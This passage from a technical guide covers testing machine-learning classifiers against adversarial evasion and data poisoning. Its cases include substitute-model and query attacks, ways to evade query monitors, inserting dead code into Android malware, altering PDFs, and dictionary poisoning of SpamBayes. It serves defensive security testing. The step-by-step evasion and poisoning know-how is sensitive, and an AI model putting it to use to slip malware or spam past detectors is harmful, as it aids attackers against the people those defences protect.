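The theory assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values and that the same input always gets the same answer. Some defences deliberately break the second assumption. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) answer each query with a random selection from a pool of models. Using synthetic data, they judge the defence by how many more queries Nelson and colleagues' search then needs. A tester of such a defence should also let the attacker repeat each query and take the most common answer, since a search that relies on one answer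 per query can easily go wrong.

### Attacking through a substitute model

Neural networks rarely have convex regions, so attacks on them lack these guarantees. The three main approaches differ in what the attacker has to see.

The first is to train a substitute model and attack that. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the target's labels and a small set of realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit. The attacker queries the target for a label for each input and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then takes a small step from each input in the direction given by the substitute's gradient, adds the new inputs to the set, and repeats. The set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Finally, the attacker runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting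 inputs to the target.

This works because adversarial inputs often transfer from one model to another. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the inputs that Papernot and colleagues made this way. The substitute's type and size mattered little, but the choice of queries mattered a lot. Substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial inputs also transfer between models trained by different techniques. With 800 queries to each service, its attack made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of adversarial inputs and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%.

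The researchers had created these models in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service trains on the customer's data, unlike Google's ready-made image classifier, Cloud Vision. The high success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well attacks would work on a large model that a company trains on its own data.

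Transfer can also work without any queries to the target. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, optimised an image filter of nine numbers, similar to the filters that photo software uses to sharpen edges. Applying the filter once to a picture fooled different neural networks 30% to 80% of the time. The attacker needs full access to a model to design the filter, but that model need not be the target.

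### Searching with scores

The second approach needs the target's scores. An attacker who can see them can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time:

∂f/∂xⱼ ≈ [f(x + βeⱼ) − f(x − βeⱼ)] / 2β

An attacker can estimate how the classifier's score changes with feature j by raising the feature by a small amount β, lowering it by the same amount from its original value, and comparing the two scores. This takes two queries per feature, so a complete estimate for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features, takes about 301,000 queries. Attackers can avoid most of these queries by changing many features at once in random directions.

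Query attacks can also work without gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such attack, which is part of AutoAttack. It first adds vertical stripes to the image. It then repeatedly recolours a square at a random position, keeping each change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares get smaller as the search continues. On ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

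### Searching with decisions alone

The third approach works even when a security product reveals only whether it blocked an input, as many do. The attacker starts from an input that passes, such as a harmless picture, and uses binary search between it and the harmful picture to find the boundary where blocking starts. The attacker then tries slightly different directions, keeps those in which the boundary is closer to the harmful picture, and repeats.

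The first method of this type, Boundary Attack, originally needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared it with later methods on 500 ImageNet images. They counted a query as blocked if the network still gave the class the attacker wanted to escape. The table shows the median number of queries to reach a change of the given size.

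| Attack | Size of change | All queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2, 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2, 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞, 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞, 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

An L2 change of 10 is large by white-box standards. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with full knowledge of a different ImageNet network, needed an average change of only 0.32. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the change. A median also doesn't show how easy the easiest inputs are to attack, and these matter most when the attacker has many harmful inputs and doesn't care which of them gets through.

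### Why blocked queries matter more

On a social network, uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but an upload that the filter blocks may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (blocked queries × cost of being blocked).

The filter blocked at least half the queries in every row of the table. Attacks that use scores are even more conspicuous, because they usually start from the harmful input, and the filter blocks every query until one succeeds.

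An attacker can reduce the number of blocked queries by searching differently. The problem is the same as a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate a passing input from a blocked one:

| Search | All queries | Blocked queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about 10 | about 5 |
| Large steps from the passing side, then small ones | up to about 63 | 2 |
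| Small steps from the passing side | up to 1,000 | 1 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into existing attacks and tested one of them, a stealthy version of RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthy version needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. Under a policy like Facebook's, which restricts an account after seven violations, the stealthy version would use up about 12 accounts instead of 25.

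The changes to the pictures, of 32 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, were noticeable, but the content was still recognisable. Real image files store colours as whole numbers, so the attacker couldn't make the fine adjustments that these methods rely on in the laboratory. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is why the commercial detector was harder to evade than their research models. A tester who sends unrounded numbers straight to the model will probably overestimate how well the attack works.

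Attacks limited by L2 distance need more extra queries to be stealthy. The stealthiest version of HopSkipJump cut blocked queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed hundreds of times more queries in total. It is worthwhile only if a blocked query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues make an educated guess, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can send millions of passing queries for every hundred blocked ones, which also costs money, and presents attacks for ratios between the two extremes.

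### Watching for similar queries

Searches like these send long runs of very similar inputs, and a defender who stores past queries can look for them. Chen and colleagues proposed the first such defence in 2020. It stores each account's recent queries and raises an alarm when too many are alike. Because it checks each account separately, an attacker can avoid it by spreading the queries over many accounts. Blacklight (2022) addresses this by reducing every query to a set of short codes and comparing them with the codes of past queries from all users. A third method counts how many of an account's inputs fall close to the decision boundary.

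Innocent users can trigger these alarms too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical because nothing in the scene has moved. It also reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack.

Several other attacks get past Blacklight. OARS treats each rejection as feedback and adjusts its queries until the rejections stop. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a method that varies its queries randomly enough that their codes don't match. On ImageNet, Blacklight never detected this method, but it detected one rival method 95% of the time and the others every time. A tester who had tried only the older methods would have thought Blacklight was almost perfect.

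In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train an attacker that beats Blacklight without needing to see any rejections. They also built a defence that can give misleading answers instead of refusing, and it withstood OARS. They conclude that a robust model also needs monitoring, but that monitoring is not enough by itself.

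Monitoring for similar queries and penalising blocked ones may work better together. An attacker who approaches the boundary in 1,000 tiny steps avoids blocked queries but sends 1,000 nearly identical inputs, which Blacklight is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such monitors.

### What to test

The threat model determines which limits on querying matter. If a malware detector runs on the attacker's own laptop and sends no reports to its maker, a blocked query has no consequences for the attacker, and the tester can search using only the detector's decisions for as long as computing time allows. Rate limits and account bans can work for a webmail filter because it runs on the provider's servers.

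The tester should calculate how many queries a rate limit allows in total. If a webmail service accepts 100 messages a day from each account, a spammer with 20 accounts can send 60,000 in a month. That is more than twice the median number of queries Lowd and Meek needed when they used common words to attack naive Bayes. To stop even this inefficient attack, the limit would have to apply across accounts or be much lower.

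The tester should run the attacks against the complete system, with its limits and logging switched on. A transfer attack is a sensible first attempt because it needs the fewest queries to the target. A search that uses only the classifier's decisions can follow. A score-based search is worth adding if outsiders can see scores anywhere, as they could in Proofpoint's email headers. For each input, the tester records how many queries were sent, and how many of those were blocked, before the first success and before the first alarm. If the success came first, the monitoring was too slow. The tester can then plot a security evaluation curve, which shows the share of inputs that evade the classifier against the number of blocked queries. Owners should also check that the logs keep the inputs that passed, since they contain most of the evidence of a stealthy search.

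Returning only "blocked" or "delivered" rules out the score-based approach and is usually easy to do. This slows attackers down but doesn't move the decision boundary, and the other two approaches need only labels or no answers at all. Papernot and colleagues found that their attack also evaded defences that had made white-box attacks harder, because those defences didn't change the gradients of the attacker's substitute model.

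If a classifier fails a white-box test but withstands 10,000 queries on the same inputs, its owner is relying on nobody stealing the model, training a good substitute or sending more queries. One success may do a lot of damage, because a spammer who finds a message that passes can send it to millions of people until the filter changes.

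## Testing evasion with files and messages that must still work

Almost any small change to a picture's pixels gives another valid picture, but a small change to a program or document can break it. If a malware author alters a program until a detector passes it, but the altered program crashes, the attack has failed. A test with files or messages therefore has to check both that the classifier passes each altered input and that the input still does its harm.

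### Feature values that match no working file

Software can compute features from a file, but it usually cannot turn a list of features back into a file. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), for example, Šrndić and Laskov ran a gradient attack on the features of a malicious PDF file. The resulting values included a file size of −426,760 bytes, a format version of −4, and a zero-length author's name containing two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The researchers then built the nearest real file they could, which was 26,782 bytes long and had an 11-character author's name.

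Norm-bounded budgets suit images because a picture looks much the same after a tiny change to every pixel. Many malware features are either 0 or 1, such as whether a program asks for access to text messages. An L∞ budget below 1 then allows no changes, and a budget of 1 allows all of them. Counting the changed features makes more sense but is still a poor measure of the attacker's work. One copied block of code can add many features at once, while removing a single feature may be impossible if the malware depends on it.

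Real changes also have side effects. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe them with the formula

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here z is the original file, x is its list of features, T is the alteration, and φ computes the features. The attacker wants the change δ but also gets η, the changes needed to keep the file valid and realistic.

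In the toy spam filter described earlier, a message containing only "prize" scores +1.0. Adding "meeting" would lower the score to −0.4 and get the message delivered. But if the spammer adds it in a natural sentence, such as "Click to join the meeting", the word "click" adds 1.5, and the filter blocks the message at +1.1. If the message already contained "click", the same sentence would not add another 1.5.

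Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working file can evade a classifier only if some permitted change to its features would also evade it. An attack on the features is therefore a useful first check. If it succeeds, a working file with those features may not exist, unless the attacker can set every feature independently, as with pixels.

### Four constraints on a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack on real objects to state four constraints in advance:

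- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what the original did. No method can decide this for all programs, so the tester chooses a set of tests that both versions have to pass, such as contacting the same server.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this often requires human judges.
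- Robustness to preprocessing means that the alteration survives whatever the defender's other software does to the input, such as compressing an image or deleting code that never runs. If A is one of these steps, then A(T(z)) = T(z).

A spammer who adds harmless words in white text on a white background can meet the first three constraints, because the offer is still legible and the reader sees nothing odd. But a filter that discards invisible text before it counts words would undo the attack.

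Earlier attacks on Android detectors have weaknesses when judged by these constraints. Yang and colleagues' attack broke most of the apps it altered. Grosse and colleagues only added lines to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The app still works, but a defender can find and ignore permissions that no code uses.

How strictly to apply each constraint depends on the threat model. For example, plausibility matters much more when analysts examine suspicious files than when a detector on a laptop classifies files without human review.

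### Attacks on PDF detectors

Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored PDF files for maliciousness using 202 features. Its designers had publicly described 135 of these. The researchers could set 35 features to almost any value and increase another 33.

The researchers exploited a difference in how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers read a file. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where a short section called the trailer gives the position of an index to the contents. It then jumps to the index and ignores anything between the index and the trailer. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end, so it counted dummy content that the researchers had placed there.

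The researchers altered 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. When they knew only some of the features, they lowered the median score to about 33%. When they also knew the training data and the algorithm, they lowered it to about 28%. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. Preprocessing can counter the attack, though, because a defender who knows about the gap where the attack inserts content can easily check it.

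The researchers also repeated an attack that PDFrate's designers had simulated by editing feature values directly. The simulated attack severely reduced the detector's accuracy. With real files, the attack had some effect when they changed one or two features, but almost none when they tried to change more, because each change disturbed other features. They could also modify only five of the ten most important features. A test on feature values alone would have greatly exaggerated the danger from this attack.

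Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, let a program search for evasive files by trial and error:

1. Make up to 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing parts, using material from harmless PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a PDF reader on an isolated virtual machine, and reject it if it no longer makes the original's network requests.
3. Get the classifier's score for each variant.
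4. Keep the most promising variants, alter them again, and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

The search evaded both Hidost and a local copy of PDFrate with working variants of all 500 test files. Šrndić and Laskov had been almost unable to evade Hidost in 2013. On one desktop computer, the search took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost. Running the variants took most of that time, but faster checks that only looked for malicious code would have accepted many broken files.

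The variants also showed what the classifiers had learned. Malware authors rarely put text in their PDFs, so PDFrate treated a file without fonts as suspicious. Adding harmless pages to one malicious file lowered its score from 0.998 to 0.43.

Of the 2,859 variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, and the other 2,098 (73%) removed some. Attackers can delete content because malicious files contain plenty of optional parts, although many researchers had assumed that any deletion would break the malware. For example, the PDF reader in this experiment ran a script even without the keyword that normally marks it.

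The 100% success rate applies only to files that both classifiers had detected. Of the 1,384 files that otherwise suited the experiment, Hidost detected only 502 before anyone altered them. A test report should give this figure too, because an attacker can send the files the detector already misses.

### Moving code between Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four constraints. The attack inserts code from harmless apps into a malicious one. It first finds the features that lower the detector's score most, then extracts code that produces them from the harmless apps, along with everything that code needs. It adds these fragments, most useful first, until the detector should classify the malicious app as harmless.

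The added code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. The condition is complicated enough that software looking for unused code cannot easily tell that it is always false. To avoid suspicion, the attack adds at most one new permission with each fragment, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

The researchers tested the attack with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. One target was DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. The other was Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN hardened by spreading its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack evaded both detectors with every app that the researchers' software managed to alter.

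Sec-SVM did force the attack to add more features, but inserting the code usually took under 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Its designers had measured the attacker's effort by the number of changed features, and Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that this overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

The researchers left out apps that their software crashed on, which is reasonable for testing whether a detector can stop altered apps. The omission matters more when measuring an attack's success rate, because it raises the rate. Suppose a detector catches 1,000 malicious apps, the tester's software fails on 200 of them, and 600 of the remaining 800 evade the detector and still work. The attack succeeded on 60% of the detected apps, or 75% of those the software could alter. The higher figure is a better guide to what an attacker with better software might achieve.

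Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started, but did not test every function. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that producing altered apps that both build and keep working had remained an open problem. Its attack rewrites an app's compiled code directly, avoiding the failures that often occur when software repackages an app. The attack can add items such as web addresses and calls to system functions, and disguise existing ones.

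### A score that cannot fall when content is added

Attackers who only add content rely on harmless features to outweigh harmful ones. A monotone classifier prevents this, because adding a feature can never lower its score.

The toy spam filter becomes monotone if its owner sets the three negative weights to zero. "Prize click" then scores +2.5 however many harmless words the spammer adds. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) gives the general method, a monotone classifier that uses only features an attacker can increase but not decrease. It also shows that every robust detector can take this form with suitably redefined features.

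Herzog and colleagues tested the idea on 224,965 Android apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2024. About one in ten was malware, meaning that at least two VirusTotal scanners had flagged it. The researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2021, tuned them on apps from the first half of 2022, and tested them on apps from the following 30 months. Every month, they also trained each detector on 400 newly labelled apps, usually the ones it was least certain about.

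Five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to a malicious app, choosing from a collection of 33,280. The table gives their average success over the test period against non-monotone detectors.

| Attacker | How it chooses fragments | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random from the whole collection | 62.3% |
| Informed random | At random from those that change features the detector uses | 82.8% |
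| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's responses | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping a fragment only if the score falls | 89.5% |
| APG, Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | With full knowledge of the model, taking the fragment that lowers the score most | 96.4% |

The white-box attack, APG, succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every ordinary detector from earlier research except RAMDA, against which it succeeded 64.4% of the time. Even the blind attacker usually evaded these detectors, which suggests that many of them would fail a test that takes little skill to run. None of the five attackers evaded any monotone detector.

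Herzog and colleagues' own monotone detector, MalSets, works in four steps:

1. A text encoder turns each feature's name, such as that of a permission, into a list of numbers. It can do this even for names that never appeared in training.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. Max pooling compares the lists for all the app's features and keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions.
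4. The final layer, or monotone head, multiplies these 200 values by weights that cannot be negative and adds them up, along with a constant.

If a malicious feature has the value 0.9 in some position, a thousand harmless features with a value of 0.2 leave the maximum at 0.9. For an app with features S and any added features o, the pooled values r therefore satisfy

r(S with o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S),

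and because no weight in the head is negative, the final score satisfies

f(S with o) ≥ f(S).

The guarantee needs both max pooling and this design's head. With max pooling but an ordinary head, the white-box attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time. The attack could not lower any of the 200 values, but it could raise those with negative weights. In an ordinary neural network, making only the last layer's weights non-negative did not help either, because added features could still cancel harmful ones in earlier layers.

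### What the guarantee costs

A monotone detector cannot count anything as evidence that an input is harmless. The original toy filter scores a legitimate message containing "prize", "meeting" and "regards" at −1.2 and delivers it, but the monotone version scores it at +1.0 and blocks it. The filter's owner could raise the threshold, but then more spam would get through.

Herzog and colleagues measured this cost with the F1 score, which penalises both missed malware and false alarms:

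F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

The table compares four designs with their monotone versions. White-box attacks did not change the monotone versions' scores.

| Design | Ordinary version, no attack | Ordinary version, white-box attack | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 0.0% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
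| Max pooling with a text encoder | 48.1% | 2.3% | 38.4% |

Max pooling has the smallest relative drop in F1, but a fall from 48.1% to 38.4% is still large. Whether the drop is worth accepting depends on how much malware is disguised. By the formula for F1, the ordinary version also falls to about 38.4% once attackers successfully disguise a quarter of the malware it would otherwise catch. If they disguise less than that, the ordinary version has the better F1. An owner who considers a missed attack worse than a false alarm might switch below that threshold, though it would be sensible to compare the two error rates directly first.

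Part of a monotone detector's loss in accuracy comes from using too few features. If a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious one, the detector has to score it at least as high as the malicious app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware when detectors used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when detectors could use every feature name.

MalSets is a strong defence against one type of attack, though the evidence for it comes from a single dataset. Its guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features. Herzog and colleagues consider it an open problem to do this without breaking the malware, but *DroidBreaker*'s disguises and the variants that evaded Hidost are good reasons to include such changes in a test. Monotonicity also doesn't protect the training data from poisoning.

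The researchers calculated the attacks from the stored effects of each code fragment, without rebuilding the apps. Some of the apps counted as evading the ordinary detectors might therefore not have worked. This doesn't weaken the result for MalSets, because its guarantee covers any added features, even those a working app couldn't contain.

### Retraining on files that got through

A detector's owner can also add evasive files to the training data with the correct label. Šrndić and Laskov tried this on a copy of PDFrate. Training on altered files from one attack protected the detector against that attack, but its accuracy against their own attack was below 10%. When they trained it on examples of their own attack instead, it resisted their attack.

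Herzog and colleagues tested retraining over a longer period. From January 2022, the white-box attacker altered every malicious app, and the altered versions replaced the originals among the apps available for monthly labelling. The attacker stopped adding code to an app as soon as the detector classified it as benign. The table compares attack success with and without these altered apps in the monthly training, and gives the F1 score before the attack and after retraining.

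| Detector | Success, clean retraining | Success, retraining on altered apps | F1, no attack | F1, altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 100% | 100% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5% | 17.4% |
| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| Max pooling, ordinary head | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining helped some detectors greatly but did nothing for DREBIN. Even where it helped most, F1 ended up below MalSets' 38.4%. The attack success rates can also make a detector look better than it is, because they count only malware that the detector would have caught without the attack, and a detector that learns to catch very little leaves the attacker few chances to succeed.

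An attacker who stops just past the threshold produces apps that the detector is unsure about, which makes them the most likely to go to an analyst for labelling. In a second version of the experiment, the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident enough not to request a label. This lowered the F1 of the max-pooling detector with an ordinary head further, to 30.3%. Testers should try both versions if the detector chooses its own training examples.

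*REPLICANT* (2026) used a stronger attacker for training, a program that learns which alterations tend to work and applies what it has learned to new apps. With no more than 20 queries per app, it evaded detectors an average of 78.8% of the time. Training on its evasive apps reduced the success rates of both this attack and APG to below 17%. It also protected better against unfamiliar types of alteration than training on APG's apps did. However, the detector needed regular training on both evasive apps and newly labelled ordinary ones to stay robust for three years without losing accuracy on ordinary apps.

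A test after retraining should include an attack that the detector has not trained on. The tester should also repeat the usual accuracy test on recent files, since retraining can make a detector harder to evade but less accurate on ordinary files.

### Objects in front of a camera

Similar constraints apply when an attacker alters a physical object. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Pierazzi and colleagues describe that attack and their own in the same terms:

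| Constraint | Altered Android app | Printed eyeglass frames |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Adding code from harmless apps | Changing the frames' colours to ones a printer can reproduce, in a pattern that still works when the head turns |
| Preserved semantics | The malicious code still runs | Other people still recognise the wearer |
| Plausibility | The added code comes from real apps, and the app starts | The colours blend smoothly, so the frames look like ordinary glasses |
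| Robustness to preprocessing | The added code survives the removal of unused code | Particular lighting or distances from the camera can defeat the attack |

The glasses are easier to design than the app because the attacker can compute gradients back to the pixels, but they take more work to test. A tester has to print the frames, photograph people wearing them at different angles and distances and in different light, and report how often the attack works in each condition. Audio attacks also need physical tests. Carlini and Wagner made recordings that misled a speech recogniser even after MP3 compression but failed when played through the air.

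## Testing how poisoned data degrades or blinds a classifier

A poisoning test changes the training data, retrains the classifier, and measures how much worse it performs, whereas an evasion test changes only the inputs to an already trained classifier. The attacker may want to cause so many false alarms that the owner switches the classifier off (an availability violation), or to make the classifier miss something it used to catch (an integrity violation). Two studies by largely the same researchers, one of a spam filter and one of a network monitor, show that an attacker can achieve either aim with little planted data.

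### Making a spam filter unusable

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads by 2008. That year, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it using only correctly labelled spam.

SpamBayes scores each word separately. If n training messages contain the word, its score is

f = (0.5 + n × P) / (1 + n), where P = spam share / (spam share + legitimate share).

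The two shares are the proportions of spam and of legitimate mail that contain the word. A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. The 0.5 keeps a word's score from becoming extreme when the filter has seen the word only once or twice. The filter then takes the words in a message whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and combines their scores into a message score between 0 and 1, using a statistical test that treats each word as independent evidence. It delivers messages that score up to 0.15, blocks those above 0.9, and marks the rest "unsure".

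Putting a word into a spam message raises that word's score and hardly affects other words' scores. The attacker therefore does best by including every word that legitimate mail might contain. No message can include every possible word, but a dictionary is a fair substitute, so the researchers call this a dictionary attack.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the fullest results. Nelson trained a spam filter on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam, plus 101 attack messages (1% of the total).

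| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common in Usenet discussions | 37% |
| The 25,000 most common in Usenet discussions | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The Usenet lists work better for their size because they include the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker sends. At 2% of the messages, the dictionary attack contains seven times as many words as the original training set. An owner could refuse to train on very long messages, but the attacker could spread the dictionary over more, shorter ones. An attack budget for text should therefore limit the number of words as well as the number of messages.

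A second experiment, with about 1,000 training messages and the same 1% of poison, shows what happened to each class of mail:

| Attack | Legitimate: delivered | Legitimate: unsure | Legitimate: blocked | Spam: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

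The poisoned filter blocks more spam than the clean one, so a tester who measured only missed spam would conclude that the attack had improved the filter.

Some of Nelson's colleagues received emails that look like real poisoning attempts, made up of strings of rare words and advertising nothing. Nelson did not see enough of them to poison a large commercial filter.

### Why rare words are easiest to move

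Because of the scoring formula, a few messages do a lot of damage. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain both "dahlia" and "meeting".

| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dahlia | 0 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| meeting | 250 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

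The attacker's 101 examples make little difference for "meeting", which had already appeared 1,250 times in the filter's training data, but they far outnumber the two earlier appearances of "dahlia".

Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, but Huang and colleagues point out that most words are rare, so an ordinary email will probably contain several. An attacker who has poisoned all the rare words doesn't need to know which ones will appear.

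Nelson also tested a targeted version called the focused attack, in which the attacker guesses some of the words in one expected email. The poison was again 1% of about 1,000 training messages. When the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, the attack got 22% of the targets blocked or marked unsure. That share rose to 70% with 30% of the words and 94% with half.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of targets. In their earlier experiment, Nelson and colleagues gave the attacker an even chance of guessing each word and added 100 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. The classifier misclassified only 32% of the targets. Nelson later used only targets with more than 100 words and fixed the exact share of words the attacker knew, and the attack succeeded far more often. A test report should describe the targets as well as the success rate.

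### Blinding a spam filter and a network monitor

Poisoning can also make SpamBayes let spam through, if the attacker can get messages into the training set labeled as legitimate mail. In Nelson's attack, the attacker copies the text of ordinary emails but sends it with the headers of a planned spam campaign. Some users won't bother to mark such a message as spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, more than 80% of the campaign's spam got past the filter, compared with about 10% before. The filter still blocked most other spam, because that spam had different headers.

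In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues blinded the network detector mentioned earlier, which flags unusual surges of traffic. Nelson describes the study in detail. Every five minutes, the detector measures the traffic on each link of Abilene, a network that connected American research institutions. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the data varies most. Four directions account for most of the normal variation on this network. The detector subtracts the variation along those four and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

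Before flooding a route, the attacker sends varying amounts of extra traffic along it. PCA includes this variation in its model of normal traffic, which shifts its principal components towards that route. When the flood starts, the monitor subtracts much of it as normal traffic, and the remainder may be too small to trigger an alarm.

The researchers poisoned one week of real traffic data, trained the monitor on it, and simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in every five-minute interval of the next week. That made about 290,000 floods for each set of training data.

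| What the attacker can see | Average extra traffic | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack on the training data | 0% | 3.67% |
| Traffic where the route enters the network | 10% | 28% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| All traffic, including future traffic | 30% | over 90% |

Nobody could have the knowledge assumed in the last two rows. The researchers included those rows to find the limits of the attack. The 28% figure is more realistic because the attacker needs to watch only one point.

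A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the attacker can instead add a little more each week as the monitor retrains. In this "boiling frog" attack, growth of 5% a week raised the share of missed floods to 50% in three weeks. Reaching 50% in a single week took a rise of about 18%. The monitor removed suspicious intervals from its data before each retraining, but when the attacker went slowly, it removed only about 5% of the planted traffic.

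The gradual attack used simulated traffic with no long-term trend. The real traffic changed so much over six months that the PCA monitor often performed badly even without an attack. The simulation therefore shows that slow poisoning can work under conditions that favour the monitor, but the number of weeks needed on a real network could be quite different.

### Why forgetting old data makes poisoning cheaper

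A simpler detector makes it possible to calculate how much data a gradual attack needs. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 clean points and flags any new point farther than r from their mean. The attacker wants it to accept a point 3r from the original mean, which requires moving the mean by 2r. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the target. Each time the detector accepts one, it updates the mean, which moves the boundary closer to the target.

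If the detector keeps every accepted point, its mean gets harder to move as the data grows. The first planted point moves it by r/1,001, the next by r/1,002, and so on. By the time there are N points, the total movement is

r × (1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … + 1/N) ≈ r × ln(N/1,000).

This reaches 2r when N is 1,000 × e², or about 7,400. The attacker has to plant about 1,000 × (e² − 1), or 6,400, points.

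Now suppose the detector always holds 1,000 points, and each new point x replaces a randomly chosen old one, xᵢ. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) gives the new mean as

c′ = c + (x − xᵢ)/n.

On average, the old point lies at the current mean c, so each planted point moves the mean by r/1,000, regardless of how many were planted before it. Moving the mean by 2r therefore takes about 2,000 planted points.

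| Movement of the mean | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed if new points replace old ones |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5r | 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10r | 22 million | 10,000 |

Keeping all the data slows an attacker, but it makes the detector equally slow to follow honest changes. If the users' normal behaviour gradually moves by 5r, the detector needs as many points to catch up as an attacker would need to shift it that far. Most real detectors have to adapt, so Kloft and Laskov studied detectors with a limited memory in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010).

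The table covers the case where all new points come from the attacker. Honest points near the original mean would pull the detector's mean back. If the attacker supplies a share q of the new points, the two effects balance when the mean has moved by r × q/(1 − q). With 10% of the new data, the attacker can move the mean by only about 0.11r, no matter how long the attack lasts. With more than half, the attacker can move it past r. The detector then starts to reject the honest points, so they no longer limit how far the mean can move. The detector's owner should limit the share of new data that any one source can supply, and watch for a rise in rejected points.

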